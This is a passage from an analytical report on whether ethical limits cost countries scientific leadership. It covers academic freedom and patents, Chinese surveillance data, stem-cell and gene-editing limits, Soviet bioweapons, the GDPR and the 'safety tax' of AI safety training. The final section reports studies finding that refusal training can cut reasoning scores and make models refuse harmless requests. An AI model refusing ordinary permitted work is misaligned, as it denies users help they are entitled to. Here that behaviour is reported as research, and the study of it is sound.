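The democracy instruments are valid only if democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom. That is hard to believe, since democracies may also attract more investors and migrants, and Audretsch and colleagues concede that the condition may fail. Their citation results suggest that it does. The estimated gain in citations is more than 200% with the democracy instruments, but about 54% with the instruments based on past academic freedom. When the researchers controlled for income per head, population and migration, on a smaller sample, the democracy estimates fell to about 65%. Wealth and population probably explain much of the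 original gap.

Using past academic freedom as an instrument rules out reverse causation, because inventions made this year cannot have caused freedom five years ago. But a slow change that raised both, such as rising wealth, would still distort the result. South Korea, for example, became richer, freer and more inventive over the same decades.

Patents are also an imperfect measure. The study counts applications filed in a country, and foreign companies file wherever they want to protect their sales, so a country that opened its market could gain patents without inventing more. Patents leave out most mathematics and basic science, as well as secret weapons work. The records are incomplete for much of the century, and the researchers counted missing entries as zero. The result for the years after 1980 is similar, however.

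Academic freedom probably does increase patent applications in countries that already do a lot of research, but 41% is too precise an estimate, since it falls to 32% with the extra controls. One standard deviation more freedom was associated with more than twice as many applications among the 25 countries with the most patents, but about 5% fewer among the 82 with the fewest. Freedom to choose a research problem may not help much where there are few laboratories. In a 2023 draft, Audretsch and colleagues also estimated that the recent decline in academic freedom had reduced the world's patents by at least 4%, but they left that figure out of the published conclusion.

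This evidence does not directly measure ethical limits, and the index does not record whether a country requires consent for experiments or protects personal data. Still, the countries near the top, mainly in Europe and North America, generally have strict rules on research with people. Even if those rules held science back considerably, they did not cancel these countries' other advantages.

### Why studies of democracy disagree

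Research on democracy, as opposed to academic freedom, has produced mixed results. In *Does democracy cause innovation?* (2017), Gao, Zang and colleagues agreed that democracies innovate more than autocracies, but found that becoming democratic had no direct positive effect on the number of a country's patents, their citations or their originality. They studied 156 countries from 1964 to 2010, comparing how countries changed after becoming democratic with how others changed over the same period (a difference-in-differences method).

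Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, studied patents and trademarks in 132 countries from 1980 to 2017 and found that democracy had a positive effect. Yang and Liu (2020), in *The politics of academic innovation*, looked at research papers in 92 countries. More democratic countries published more, and other researchers cited their papers more often. Yang and Liu suggest that academic freedom is a crucial reason. Papers capture some of the research that patents miss, but comparing countries with one another is a weaker way to separate the effects of democracy and wealth than tracking changes within countries.

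In *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) tried to explain the disagreement. They suspected that democracy helps innovation indirectly, by making information flow more freely or by strengthening markets. Using patents that the United States granted to inventors from 121 countries between 2000 and 2010, they found support only for the effect through information, which they measured with an index of press freedom. An autocracy that became a democracy would gain about 6% more patents through this effect.

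That is a small gain, and their other results point the opposite way. In one of their checks, democracy's overall effect was negative, and the same change of regime would reduce patents by about 29%, although the range of uncertainty runs from a loss of about half to a gain of 5%. Few countries change regime in a single decade, so a handful of cases could account for much of this result. If democracy does work through a free press, the democracy instruments in Audretsch and colleagues' study are also less reliable, because a free press would increase patents by means other than universities.

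The studies can all be careful and still disagree. Elections and academic freedom are different things, and a government can hold elections while putting pressure on universities, or leave its engineers alone without holding any. Timing also matters because countries often become democratic during a crisis, as Russia and its neighbours did around 1990, when their research budgets were collapsing. In a before-and-after comparison, that collapse would make democracy look bad for science, even if freer institutions helped science later.

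Audretsch and colleagues recommend looking for natural experiments, in which politics suddenly changed the freedom of some researchers but not others. Waldinger's work on the German dismissals is close to such an experiment. It found large and lasting damage from the loss of good scientists, but it didn't measure what happens when a government restricts speech without expelling anyone.

### China's rise

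China is the biggest challenge to the idea that science needs political freedom. Its academic freedom score is below 0.25 and fell by 0.12 between 2011 and 2021. The state appoints deans and department heads centrally, and since 2013 every department has been required to have a leader appointed by the Communist Party. Yet Yang and Liu noted in 2020 that China had already overtaken the United States in scientific papers published.

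China's standing is even higher in AI. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, China produced 41% of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33% in 2021. It also led in total AI publications, citations and patents granted. The United States produced more of the leading models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, and more of the high-impact patents, but the two countries' best models performed almost equally well.

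The share of top papers is based on only a hundred papers a year, so the rise amounts to eight papers. Citation counts also favour countries with many researchers, because researchers tend to cite their colleagues. But China leads on several measures at once, which quirks of counting can't plausibly explain.

China's rise is consistent with the cross-country results. Taken at face value, Audretsch and colleagues' main estimate implies that China's loss of freedom between 2011 and 2021 reduced its patents by about 12%. A country whose research is growing quickly could lose that much and still overtake others. We can't observe how China would have done with freer universities, so its success shows only that a country can reach the frontier without much academic freedom.

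Money is the most obvious of several possible explanations for China's rise, as the country's total spending on research has grown enormously since 2000. Money explains less in AI. Caixin Global reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the figure for China. Chinese government funds invested $184 billion from 2000 to 2023, an average of about $8 billion a year. These figures may miss a good deal of state support and companies' own spending, but it would take a great deal of unrecorded money to close the gap.

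China also has about four times as many people as the United States and has trained a very large number of scientists and engineers. Population alone is not enough, since India has just as many people and produces far less leading research. A country that educates a large population well will find more people of exceptional ability, and this is possible under many kinds of government.

Foreign training and collaboration may have supplied some of the freedom missing in China. Whitfield, an editor at Research Europe, describes a fear that authoritarian countries use international ties to "outsource their academic freedom". Their scientists learn in open universities and build on work that others published, while the government avoids the political risk of open debate at home. If this explanation is right, progress should become harder for China as it runs out of foreign work to build on or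 loses access to foreign laboratories. Changes in migration could soon test this explanation. Caixin Global reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Fewer Chinese scientists may now train in the United States, but more may also be staying in China, so China could benefit at first.

A government can also restrict some subjects and leave others alone, as the Soviet Union did when it banned genetics but protected physics. One question in the freedom index has a separate answer for countries where scholars face constant interference "in some disciplines", but the final score does not show which ones. A Chinese historian of the Communist Party and a Chinese engineer working on image recognition have very different reasons to fear the authorities. This selective freedom probably explains much of China's strength in technical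 fields, though no cross-country study cited here tests that.

Finally, central direction may help. Yoon and colleagues cite China and Vietnam as countries that pushed researchers towards national priorities and caught up quickly. An autocracy can move money and people into a chosen field without much argument, but, as in the Soviet Union, this helps more with catching up than with finding something new.

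None of these explanations depends on China ignoring ethical limits. A democracy could spend as much, train as many engineers and send its students abroad. To find out whether fewer scruples gave China an advantage, we need a case in which Chinese developers used something that ethical rules would have prohibited.

### What police cameras did for facial recognition

China's facial-recognition industry is one such case. The software learns from very large numbers of faces, ideally with the same person filmed many times from different angles. Chinese police collect this kind of video by filming people in the street without asking their consent. A private company that wins a contract to analyse the video gets access to the data.

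Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured the value of that access. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One contract, with police in Heilongjiang province, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. They also collected Chinese firms' official registrations of new software and trained a neural network to classify the products as commercial or government software.

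The economists compared firms that had all won police contracts, but in places with different numbers of cameras. Comparing firms with and without contracts would not have worked, because the winners were older, had more capital and had already produced more software, and because a contract brings money, prestige and political contacts as well as data. The economists called a contract "data-rich" if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then compared how much each group's output grew after its first contract.

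Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. They also released about three more government products, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference.

Government work helped firms' commercial projects, although the economists had expected it to take engineers away from them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). Yang attributes this to firms being able to use the same algorithm for both. Software trained to follow a suspect through a city can also follow a shopper through a store. Firms also became better at storing and managing large datasets, but this accounted for little of the commercial gain.

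Beraja and colleagues tested many other explanations. The result held when they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, minor software updates, or firms working in their home province. It also held after they controlled for contract value and local wealth. The main weakness is the measure of output, because a count of products is a poor guide to their quality and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. The economists did find a similar increase in video recognition, one of the hardest applications.

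### Unrest, repression and new products

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), combined the contracts with records of protests and other unrest across China to examine their link to political repression. After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. Some weather makes protests more likely, so the economists used it to test whether these purchases reduced unrest. The same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology.

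Firms that won a police contract after a period of high local unrest also gained, producing about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The firms became about three times as likely to start exporting, although exporters remained rare. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that facial-recognition firms without contracts produced less as a result.

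The size of the gain is uncertain. To separate the effect of police work from that of government contracts in general, the economists compared firms hired by the police with firms hired by other agencies in the same places. The police contractors produced almost ten more products. The difference fell to four after the economists adjusted for the size of the firm and the contract, and in one version they could not distinguish it from zero. An estimate using only unrest predicted from the weather was less uncertain and also came to about four products in two years, which is still a useful gain.

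Together, the two studies are the best evidence in this field that an ethically objectionable practice produced a technical advantage. *AI-tocracy* cites a US government test of facial-recognition accuracy in which Chinese firms held the top four places. Unlike the camp experiments, the surveillance yielded something other people wanted to buy, and firms could check for themselves whether it worked.

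However, the studies compare Chinese firms with one another, so they show that more police data helped a firm, but not how far China would trail or lead other countries without it. Firms from outside China and Russia took half of the top ten places in the same accuracy test, so firms could reach that level without police video on a Chinese scale. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small inventions and do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation.

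The technical benefit also came from the data and did not depend on the repression that followed. A democracy could build a large set of faces from paid volunteers, though it would cost more and probably contain less natural footage. The ethical limit would then delay developers for as long as it took to recruit those volunteers. For facial recognition the delay might be serious, because few people would agree to let cameras follow them for months.

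### Would surveillance data help a general AI model?

Models that write, program and answer questions train mainly on text, computer code and images, much of it from the open internet. Developers then improve them by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Millions of hours of street video would do little to help a model prove a theorem or find a bug. Experience in handling huge datasets and income from government contracts may still help developers build these models.

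Police data also seems to have mattered less for China's best general models, judging by the companies that built them. Neither DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, nor ByteDance, which is best known for TikTok, made its name in police surveillance. ByteDance's model was closest to the American leader in the March 2026 comparison that Caixin Global reports. The two industries do overlap somewhat, since the facial-recognition firms that Beraja and colleagues studied included units of some large technology companies, such as Baidu.

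Government data could matter more in fields where only the state holds the records. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Beraja and colleagues point to health records and satellite data as likely cases. Satellite images raise fewer questions of consent than health records do. A government that gave developers every patient's records without their consent could speed up work on medical AI, but its advantage would be smaller over a democracy that shared such records under supervision.

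Surveillance may also hold back other AI research. In a 2021 version of their first study, Beraja and colleagues warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI can distort innovation and draw resources away from other work. Engineers improving police software, for example, are not building language models. *AI-tocracy* could not rule this out because it covered only facial recognition, and neither study measured the size of any such loss in China.

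## What happened when democracies restricted a field of research

The studies of police cameras measured what Chinese firms gained from data that an ethical rule would have denied them. The third premise is about the opposite case, in which a country loses because it accepts a limit that its rivals do not. Democracies have restricted research several times since the late 1960s, and in some cases we can follow the field for years afterwards.

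### Stem cells and the funding limit of 2001

In November 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin reported isolating human embryonic stem cells, which can renew themselves indefinitely and turn into any type of cell in the body. Doctors hoped to grow replacement tissue from them. But obtaining the cells meant destroying human embryos, and since 1995 Congress had banned federal funding for research that did so. Thomson had used money from a biotechnology company, Geron.

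On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing embryonic cell lines (stocks of cells each descended from one embryo), but not for creating or studying new ones. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009. Britain, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and China were among the countries with more permissive rules.

The limit was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it didn't restrict private or state funding. Bush's policy also allowed the first federal grants in the field, since the Clinton administration had invited applications but never funded any. The limit still caused practical problems. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the old lines, which made them a poor basis for treatments, and scientists with federal grants had to set up a separate laboratory for any work on newer lines.

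To measure the effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what American scientists would have done without the limit. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a report that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had published two months before Bush's decision. They then counted the later papers that cited these 16, separating American authors from foreign ones.

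Science was spreading to more countries anyway, so a falling American share alone would not have shown that the policy was to blame. The economists therefore made the same count for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both stem-cell research and RNA interference in 1998, and both fields had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. No government restricted RNA interference, and the techniques were so different that a laboratory could not easily move from one field to the other. The economists estimated the policy's effect by measuring how much American stem-cell work fell relative to foreign stem-cell work, after allowing for the same comparison in RNA interference.

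By this measure, American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the gap averaged 29%, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero. If every year counts equally, the shortfalls add up to nearly three years of expected American output over seven years.

The 2001 figure can't be an effect of the policy itself, because Bush announced it in August and Furman and colleagues assume that six months to a year pass between starting a project and publishing it. They attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze pending grant applications. They may be right, but a fall by half is a large response to uncertainty, and the field was so small that chance could have contributed.

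The later figures also depend on the comparison group. When the economists used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, American embryonic work was unusually low only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could switch from embryonic cells to the other kinds. But switching would have made the American fall look bigger. The weaker result could therefore mean that the United States was losing ground in stem cell research generally, for reasons unrelated to the limit.

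Rich universities drove most of the recovery. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33% on average and almost completely recovered after 2003, while at other American institutions it fell by about 46% and had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. International collaboration also helped, as papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but then returned to the expected level. State governments later spent heavily, but the rebound was well under way by December 2005, when New Jersey became the first state to fund research projects.

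### Did another country take the lead?

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the limit had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The researchers searched by topic and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells between 1999 and 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference. Britain came second with 8%, followed by China with 6%.

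The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Furman and colleagues counted papers that built on the founding discoveries, whereas Vakili and colleagues counted papers about the cells themselves. Vakili and colleagues also found only 42 papers from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe fall in that period would barely change the total for the decade. The United States could have lost a lot of early work and still finished the decade far ahead.

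Bush's limit most affected the research it targeted, the creation of new embryonic stem-cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, separated research on creating new lines from research on using them. The American share of papers on new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while China and Britain each gained about 17 percentage points. Over the same years, the American share of all embryonic stem-cell papers rose from 22% to 30%. Only 94 papers in eleven years were about new lines, so a few papers could change the shares for new lines substantially. The American share of papers on new lines was 24% for the whole period, so it must have recovered strongly after 2005.

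Countries with stricter limits did worse. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, where law or prevailing opinion constrained the research itself. Together they contributed to 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells, but to 28% of papers on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference. Germany's share was about half its share in the other two fields, and Japan's was less than half. American scientists who lost federal support could look for donors, but that was no help where the work was illegal. Opinion in these countries may have discouraged some scientists even without a law, but these figures are still good evidence that a limit can make a country fall behind in the restricted work.

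Japan then took the lead in a substitute. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University returned ordinary mouse cells to a state much like that of embryonic cells, and in 2007 his group and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells. Making these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, doesn't destroy embryos. Yamanaka has said that he looked for the method partly to avoid using embryos. We can't know whether he would have made the discovery if embryo research had been unrestricted, but the limits made it more valuable.

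Nearly twenty years later, Japan became the first country to approve treatments made from these cells, according to Jiji Press' *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026). It gave conditional approval to one treatment for heart disease and one for Parkinson's disease. But Japan does not dominate the clinical work. *A comprehensive analysis of induced pluripotent stem cell (iPSC) production and applications* lists 20 trials of treatments, including eight in the United States and seven in China.

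The substitute has not made embryonic cells unnecessary either. *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy* lists five trials, of which three use embryonic cells, one in North America, one in South Korea, and one in Sweden and Britain. In January 2026 the NIH (2026) stopped approving new embryonic lines while it reviewed whether the alternatives could replace them, though scientists may keep using the 503 lines it had already approved. The ISSCR, the international society of stem-cell researchers, replied that embryonic cells remain the "gold standard".

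### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar conference

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two Californian scientists, showed that they could splice a gene into a bacterium, which would then copy it. Some biologists worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours.

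This moratorium lasted about seven months. Nobody could enforce it, but there is no well-documented case of a scientist breaking it. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound laboratories that took federal money, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

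No study of this period is comparable to the one by Furman and colleagues, so the size of the delay is uncertain. The best-known example is the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, which the guidelines allowed only in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Harvard had none, so in September 1978 the group flew to England to borrow one at Porton Down, a military research centre. They worked there for several weeks but failed because rat DNA had contaminated their material.

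Gilbert's team had already lost by then. Genentech, a company that Boyer had founded with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976, had worked with chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the insulin gene from chemicals. The guidelines were much less strict for synthetic genes. Genentech announced its success that same September, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982, the first drug made by genetic engineering. The rules had delayed Gilbert's team and made its work harder, but the team that beat it was also American and might have won even if there had been no rules.

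The United States went on to dominate the biotechnology industry, with Genentech and Amgen among its early leaders. American universities were already strong in molecular biology, and investors were unusually willing to back new companies. The leading European countries adopted similar precautions, so American scientists gave up little by accepting theirs. The case is therefore good evidence that a short pause followed by graded rules need not severely damage a field, but much weaker evidence about what happens when only one side holds back.

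### Biological weapons and a rival who cheated

Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference. Their government was by then secretly building a weapons programme that would use the same new techniques.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet leadership decided to do essentially the opposite at about the same time. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons completely but provided no inspections to check compliance.

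The Soviet Union then violated the convention for nearly two decades. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the Soviet program had five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. Much of the civilian side belonged to Biopreparat, which claimed to be a pharmaceutical organization. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the total staff at 65,000. Western governments learned the full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

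The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest known case of a rival signing a limit and ignoring it, and it fits the claim that ethical limits hand the lead to less scrupulous rivals. The United States left the field, and the Soviet Union acquired capabilities "far in excess" of any other known programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002). No private donor or foreign partner could have made up for the American withdrawal, because its purpose was to stop the work everywhere in the country.

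It is harder to find anything the Soviet Union gained from being ahead. There is no confirmed case of it using its biological weapons in a war. They were also nearly useless for deterring an attack, since a government cannot openly threaten to use a weapon it denies having. Nixon had given up biological weapons partly because he thought nuclear weapons were deterrent enough, and the Soviet programme did not change the nuclear balance. The programme might still have mattered enormously in a major war, so its strategic value was uncertain.

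The harms are easier to identify. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The programme also employed thousands of trained biologists while the Soviet Union failed to build a biotechnology industry that could compete abroad, although its planned economy would have made that difficult anyway. After 1991 the United States paid for projects in the former Soviet states to keep the weapons, and the expertise to make them, from spreading. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia has dismantled.

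Soviet leaders may have been responding to a suspected American germ weapons programme rather than taking advantage of American restraint. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a finding by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme, that American intelligence officers spread false stories that helped convince Soviet leaders the United States was still making such weapons after 1969. The Soviet Union appears to have expanded production of at least one weapon as a result. If its leaders believed they were matching a secret American programme, a real one would hardly have made them stop. Inspections might have helped both sides more, by showing Moscow that the Americans had stopped and Washington that the Soviets had not.

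### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. A third child was born the following year. Scientists in many countries had agreed not to attempt this, because a mistake would affect every cell in the body and could pass to later generations. An international meeting in 2015 had said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Many European countries prohibited it, and the US Congress had barred regulators from considering any application to try it.

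Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade what He Jiankui did, though they carried no serious penalty, and he needed forged ethics documents to get the work done. The common description of him as taking advantage of looser rules in China is therefore misleading.

He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5, which makes a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Some people inherit a broken version of this gene and are highly resistant to the virus. His edits differed from that version, and nobody had tested their effects. One twin also kept a working copy of the gene, so she is probably not resistant. The editing seems to have changed some cells in the embryos and missed others, so he could not learn the state of a whole embryo by testing a few of its cells.

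The experiment was also medically unnecessary. The father had HIV and the mother did not, and fertility clinics could already prevent infection safely by washing the sperm. The consent form described the study as an AIDS vaccine project.

He Jiankui's implantation of edited human embryos added almost nothing to scientific knowledge. Laboratories in China and elsewhere had been editing embryos since 2015 without implanting them, so He had no technique that others lacked. No journal published his results. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Since March 2021 Chinese criminal law has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited embryo, and national ethical guidelines issued in 2024 rule out such work in clinics.

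Meanwhile, companies that stayed within the limit were turning gene editing into medicine. In November 2023 Britain approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, the editing tool He Jiankui had used. Doctors take blood-forming cells from a patient with sickle-cell disease, edit them and put them back. The patient's children cannot inherit the changes. Vertex, a Boston company, developed the treatment with CRISPR Therapeutics, which began in Switzerland.

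The ban on implanting edited embryos does limit research, because no other experiment can show how edited children will develop. But few families need the procedure, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose an unaffected one.

### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best candidate for an ethical limit that did large and lasting harm. The European Union adopted it in 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. As NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* explains, app developers had to ask users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising. They also had to let people see, correct and erase the data held about them. The law is a consent rule, like those in medicine, but it covers almost every business that handles personal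 data.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by roughly half. In its summary of the study, the ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, attributes this to higher costs for developers and lower income from users' data.

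The economists then built a model of the app market to estimate the long-run effect. In the model, developers can't tell beforehand which apps will be popular, so when half as many appear, some of the missing ones would have been hits. They estimated that the law would reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

Kollnig and Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), argue that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law. The study has no control group of apps that the law did not affect, so the economists could not rule out that other changes in the Play Store at the same time caused some of the exits. Furman and colleagues avoided this problem in the stem-cell case by using RNA interference research as a control group. The estimate for new apps has the same weakness, since a maturing market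 might also attract fewer of them.

The claim that the loss is lasting depends on the model, because the data stop in October 2019, about a year and a half after the law took effect. Developers may have found cheaper ways to comply since then. Europeans also gained privacy as apps became less intrusive, and Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on that gain.

Even so, new apps fell by half, a large enough drop that a better comparison would probably still find a substantial effect. That does not show that Europe lost a technological lead. The law also applied to American and Asian developers who served European users, so it did not simply favour foreigners, and a count of apps is a poor measure of who is at the frontier.

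### Why some limits cost more than others

| Case | What the limit covered | How long it lasted | Other ways to do the work | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells, United States | Federal money for new cell lines | 2001 to 2009 | Private and state money, foreign partners, later a substitute | The United States kept it |
| Genetic engineering | The riskiest experiments, then graded precautions | Seven months, then rules that loosened from 1979 | Safer experiments, synthetic genes | The United States kept it |
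| Biological weapons | All offensive work | Since 1969 | None | The Soviet Union took it |
| Edited embryos | Implanting them | Still in force | Editing patients' own cells, embryo testing | Nobody gained one |
| Personal data, European Union | Most commercial use of personal data | Since 2018 | Few for apps that lived on targeted advertising | Not measured |

Whether researchers can get round a limit matters more than how broad it is. Stem cell research is the best test because the United States, Germany and Japan all restricted it in the same decade. American scientists could replace the funding they lost and kept their share of the field, while German and Japanese scientists faced limits on the work itself and did much worse than in neighbouring fields. Getting round a limit also takes resources, which is why Harvard recovered faster than less wealthy universities. A small app developer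 who depended on advertising had no donors or other income to draw on.

Whether a country keeps first place also depends on how far ahead it starts. Suppose a country produces 34% of the papers in a field, as the United States did, and its nearest rival produces 8%. If it lost 59% of its output, the worst figure in Furman and colleagues' study, it would still publish 14 papers for every eight of its rival's. With the same loss, a country that began with 15% would drop to about 6% and lose first place. The American experience with stem cells is therefore reassuring for a country with a large lead, but much less so for one only slightly ahead.

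These cases probably make limits look less damaging than they would be in a field chosen at random. Governments find it easier to restrict work they can do without. Nixon gave up weapons that the United States did not think it needed, and Bush could point to more than sixty existing cell lines, though far fewer proved usable. When a limit looks likely to do serious damage, politicians often weaken it or never pass it, so there is no case to study.

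## Whether making an AI model safer makes it less capable

Most of the limits in those cases kept researchers from doing certain work. AI developers also limit what their finished models will do, and many people assume this makes the models less capable. If it does, a rival that skips the safety work gets a stronger model from the same chips and data, even if the safety work causes no delay.

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. At this stage it will continue almost any document, including instructions for making a bomb. Developers then train it to behave better. In fine-tuning, they show it harmful requests paired with good refusals and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it responds to such requests with similar refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a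 grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Making a model safer could lower its general ability in several ways. The parameters that produce a refusal also help to solve equations, so changing them can overwrite a skill. A cautious model may refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, the model also misses anything useful it would have learned from that material.

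### From alignment tax to safety tax

Researchers first called this loss the alignment tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit the first study of it to Amanda Askell and her colleagues at Anthropic, who asked in 2021 whether aligned models were weaker than raw ones. The mild methods Askell's team tried did not harm large models. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT team used people's ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and found that the model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

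Recent papers mostly say "safety tax" and define it more exactly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, let *J* stand for a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, such as mathematics, coding or logic. The effect of safety training is then

Δ = *J*(after) − *J*(before).

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax.

The definition is clear but narrow. It leaves out the money and time that safety training takes, and it counts refusals of harmless requests only if those requests are among the reasoning problems. A model with no tax by this measure could therefore still refuse enough harmless requests to annoy its users.

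### What refusal training did to reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. The researchers tested three open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Each had 32 billion parameters and was built from the same ordinary model in Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers fine-tuned them on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times.

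The researchers tried two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they made, the model gives a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then refuses. In SafeChain, made by another team, it reasons at length first. The researchers tested ability with AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for strong school students), GPQA (science questions at PhD level) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

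The researchers ran all three ability tests on one model, s1.1-32B. Its average accuracy was 63.4% before safety training. Safety training with DirectRefusal cut this to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the original Qwen model scored before reasoning training. SafeChain cut it to 56.3%. But DirectRefusal reduced the share of harmful answers much further, from 60.4% to 0.8%, compared with 30.8% for SafeChain.

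On the other two models, whose capability was tested only on GPQA, DirectRefusal lowered scores by about 15 percentage points each. SafeChain lowered one model's score by one point and the other's by eight. The model that lost eight points did not become safer, since its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. But the SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, and DeepSeek had described the last stage of training its R1 model as improving safety and reasoning together. The disagreement over SafeChain may partly be noise. The math test AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the model s1.1-32B got three fewer right after SafeChain training. Those three questions account for almost half of the drop in its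 average score.

The DirectRefusal result is too large to explain that way, but it shows the effect of a crude method. The researchers trained a finished model only on refusals, for about ten minutes on eight chips, with no mathematics or science to maintain its other skills. Their test of harm is also strict. One of the harmful questions they reproduce asks for a Spanish swear word, which many people would be happy for a model to supply.

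Reasoning training had made the models less safe, raising s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. A developer who skipped the safety stage would therefore keep the extra accuracy but have a model that answers most harmful questions.

### Training that costs less

Xie and colleagues, one of whom had led the 2025 study, suspected that the style of the safety examples caused the damage. Researchers usually copy these examples from another model, so they don't read like the writing of the model being trained. The team had that model rewrite each example in its own words and kept the original wherever the rewrite went wrong.

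On s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the earlier model, plain DirectRefusal training cut average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rewritten examples, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the share of safe answers fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. The benefit varied considerably between sets of safety examples. Rewriting the R1-ACT set doubled accuracy after training, from 21.1% to 42.3%, but rewriting STAR-1 added only 3.4 points.

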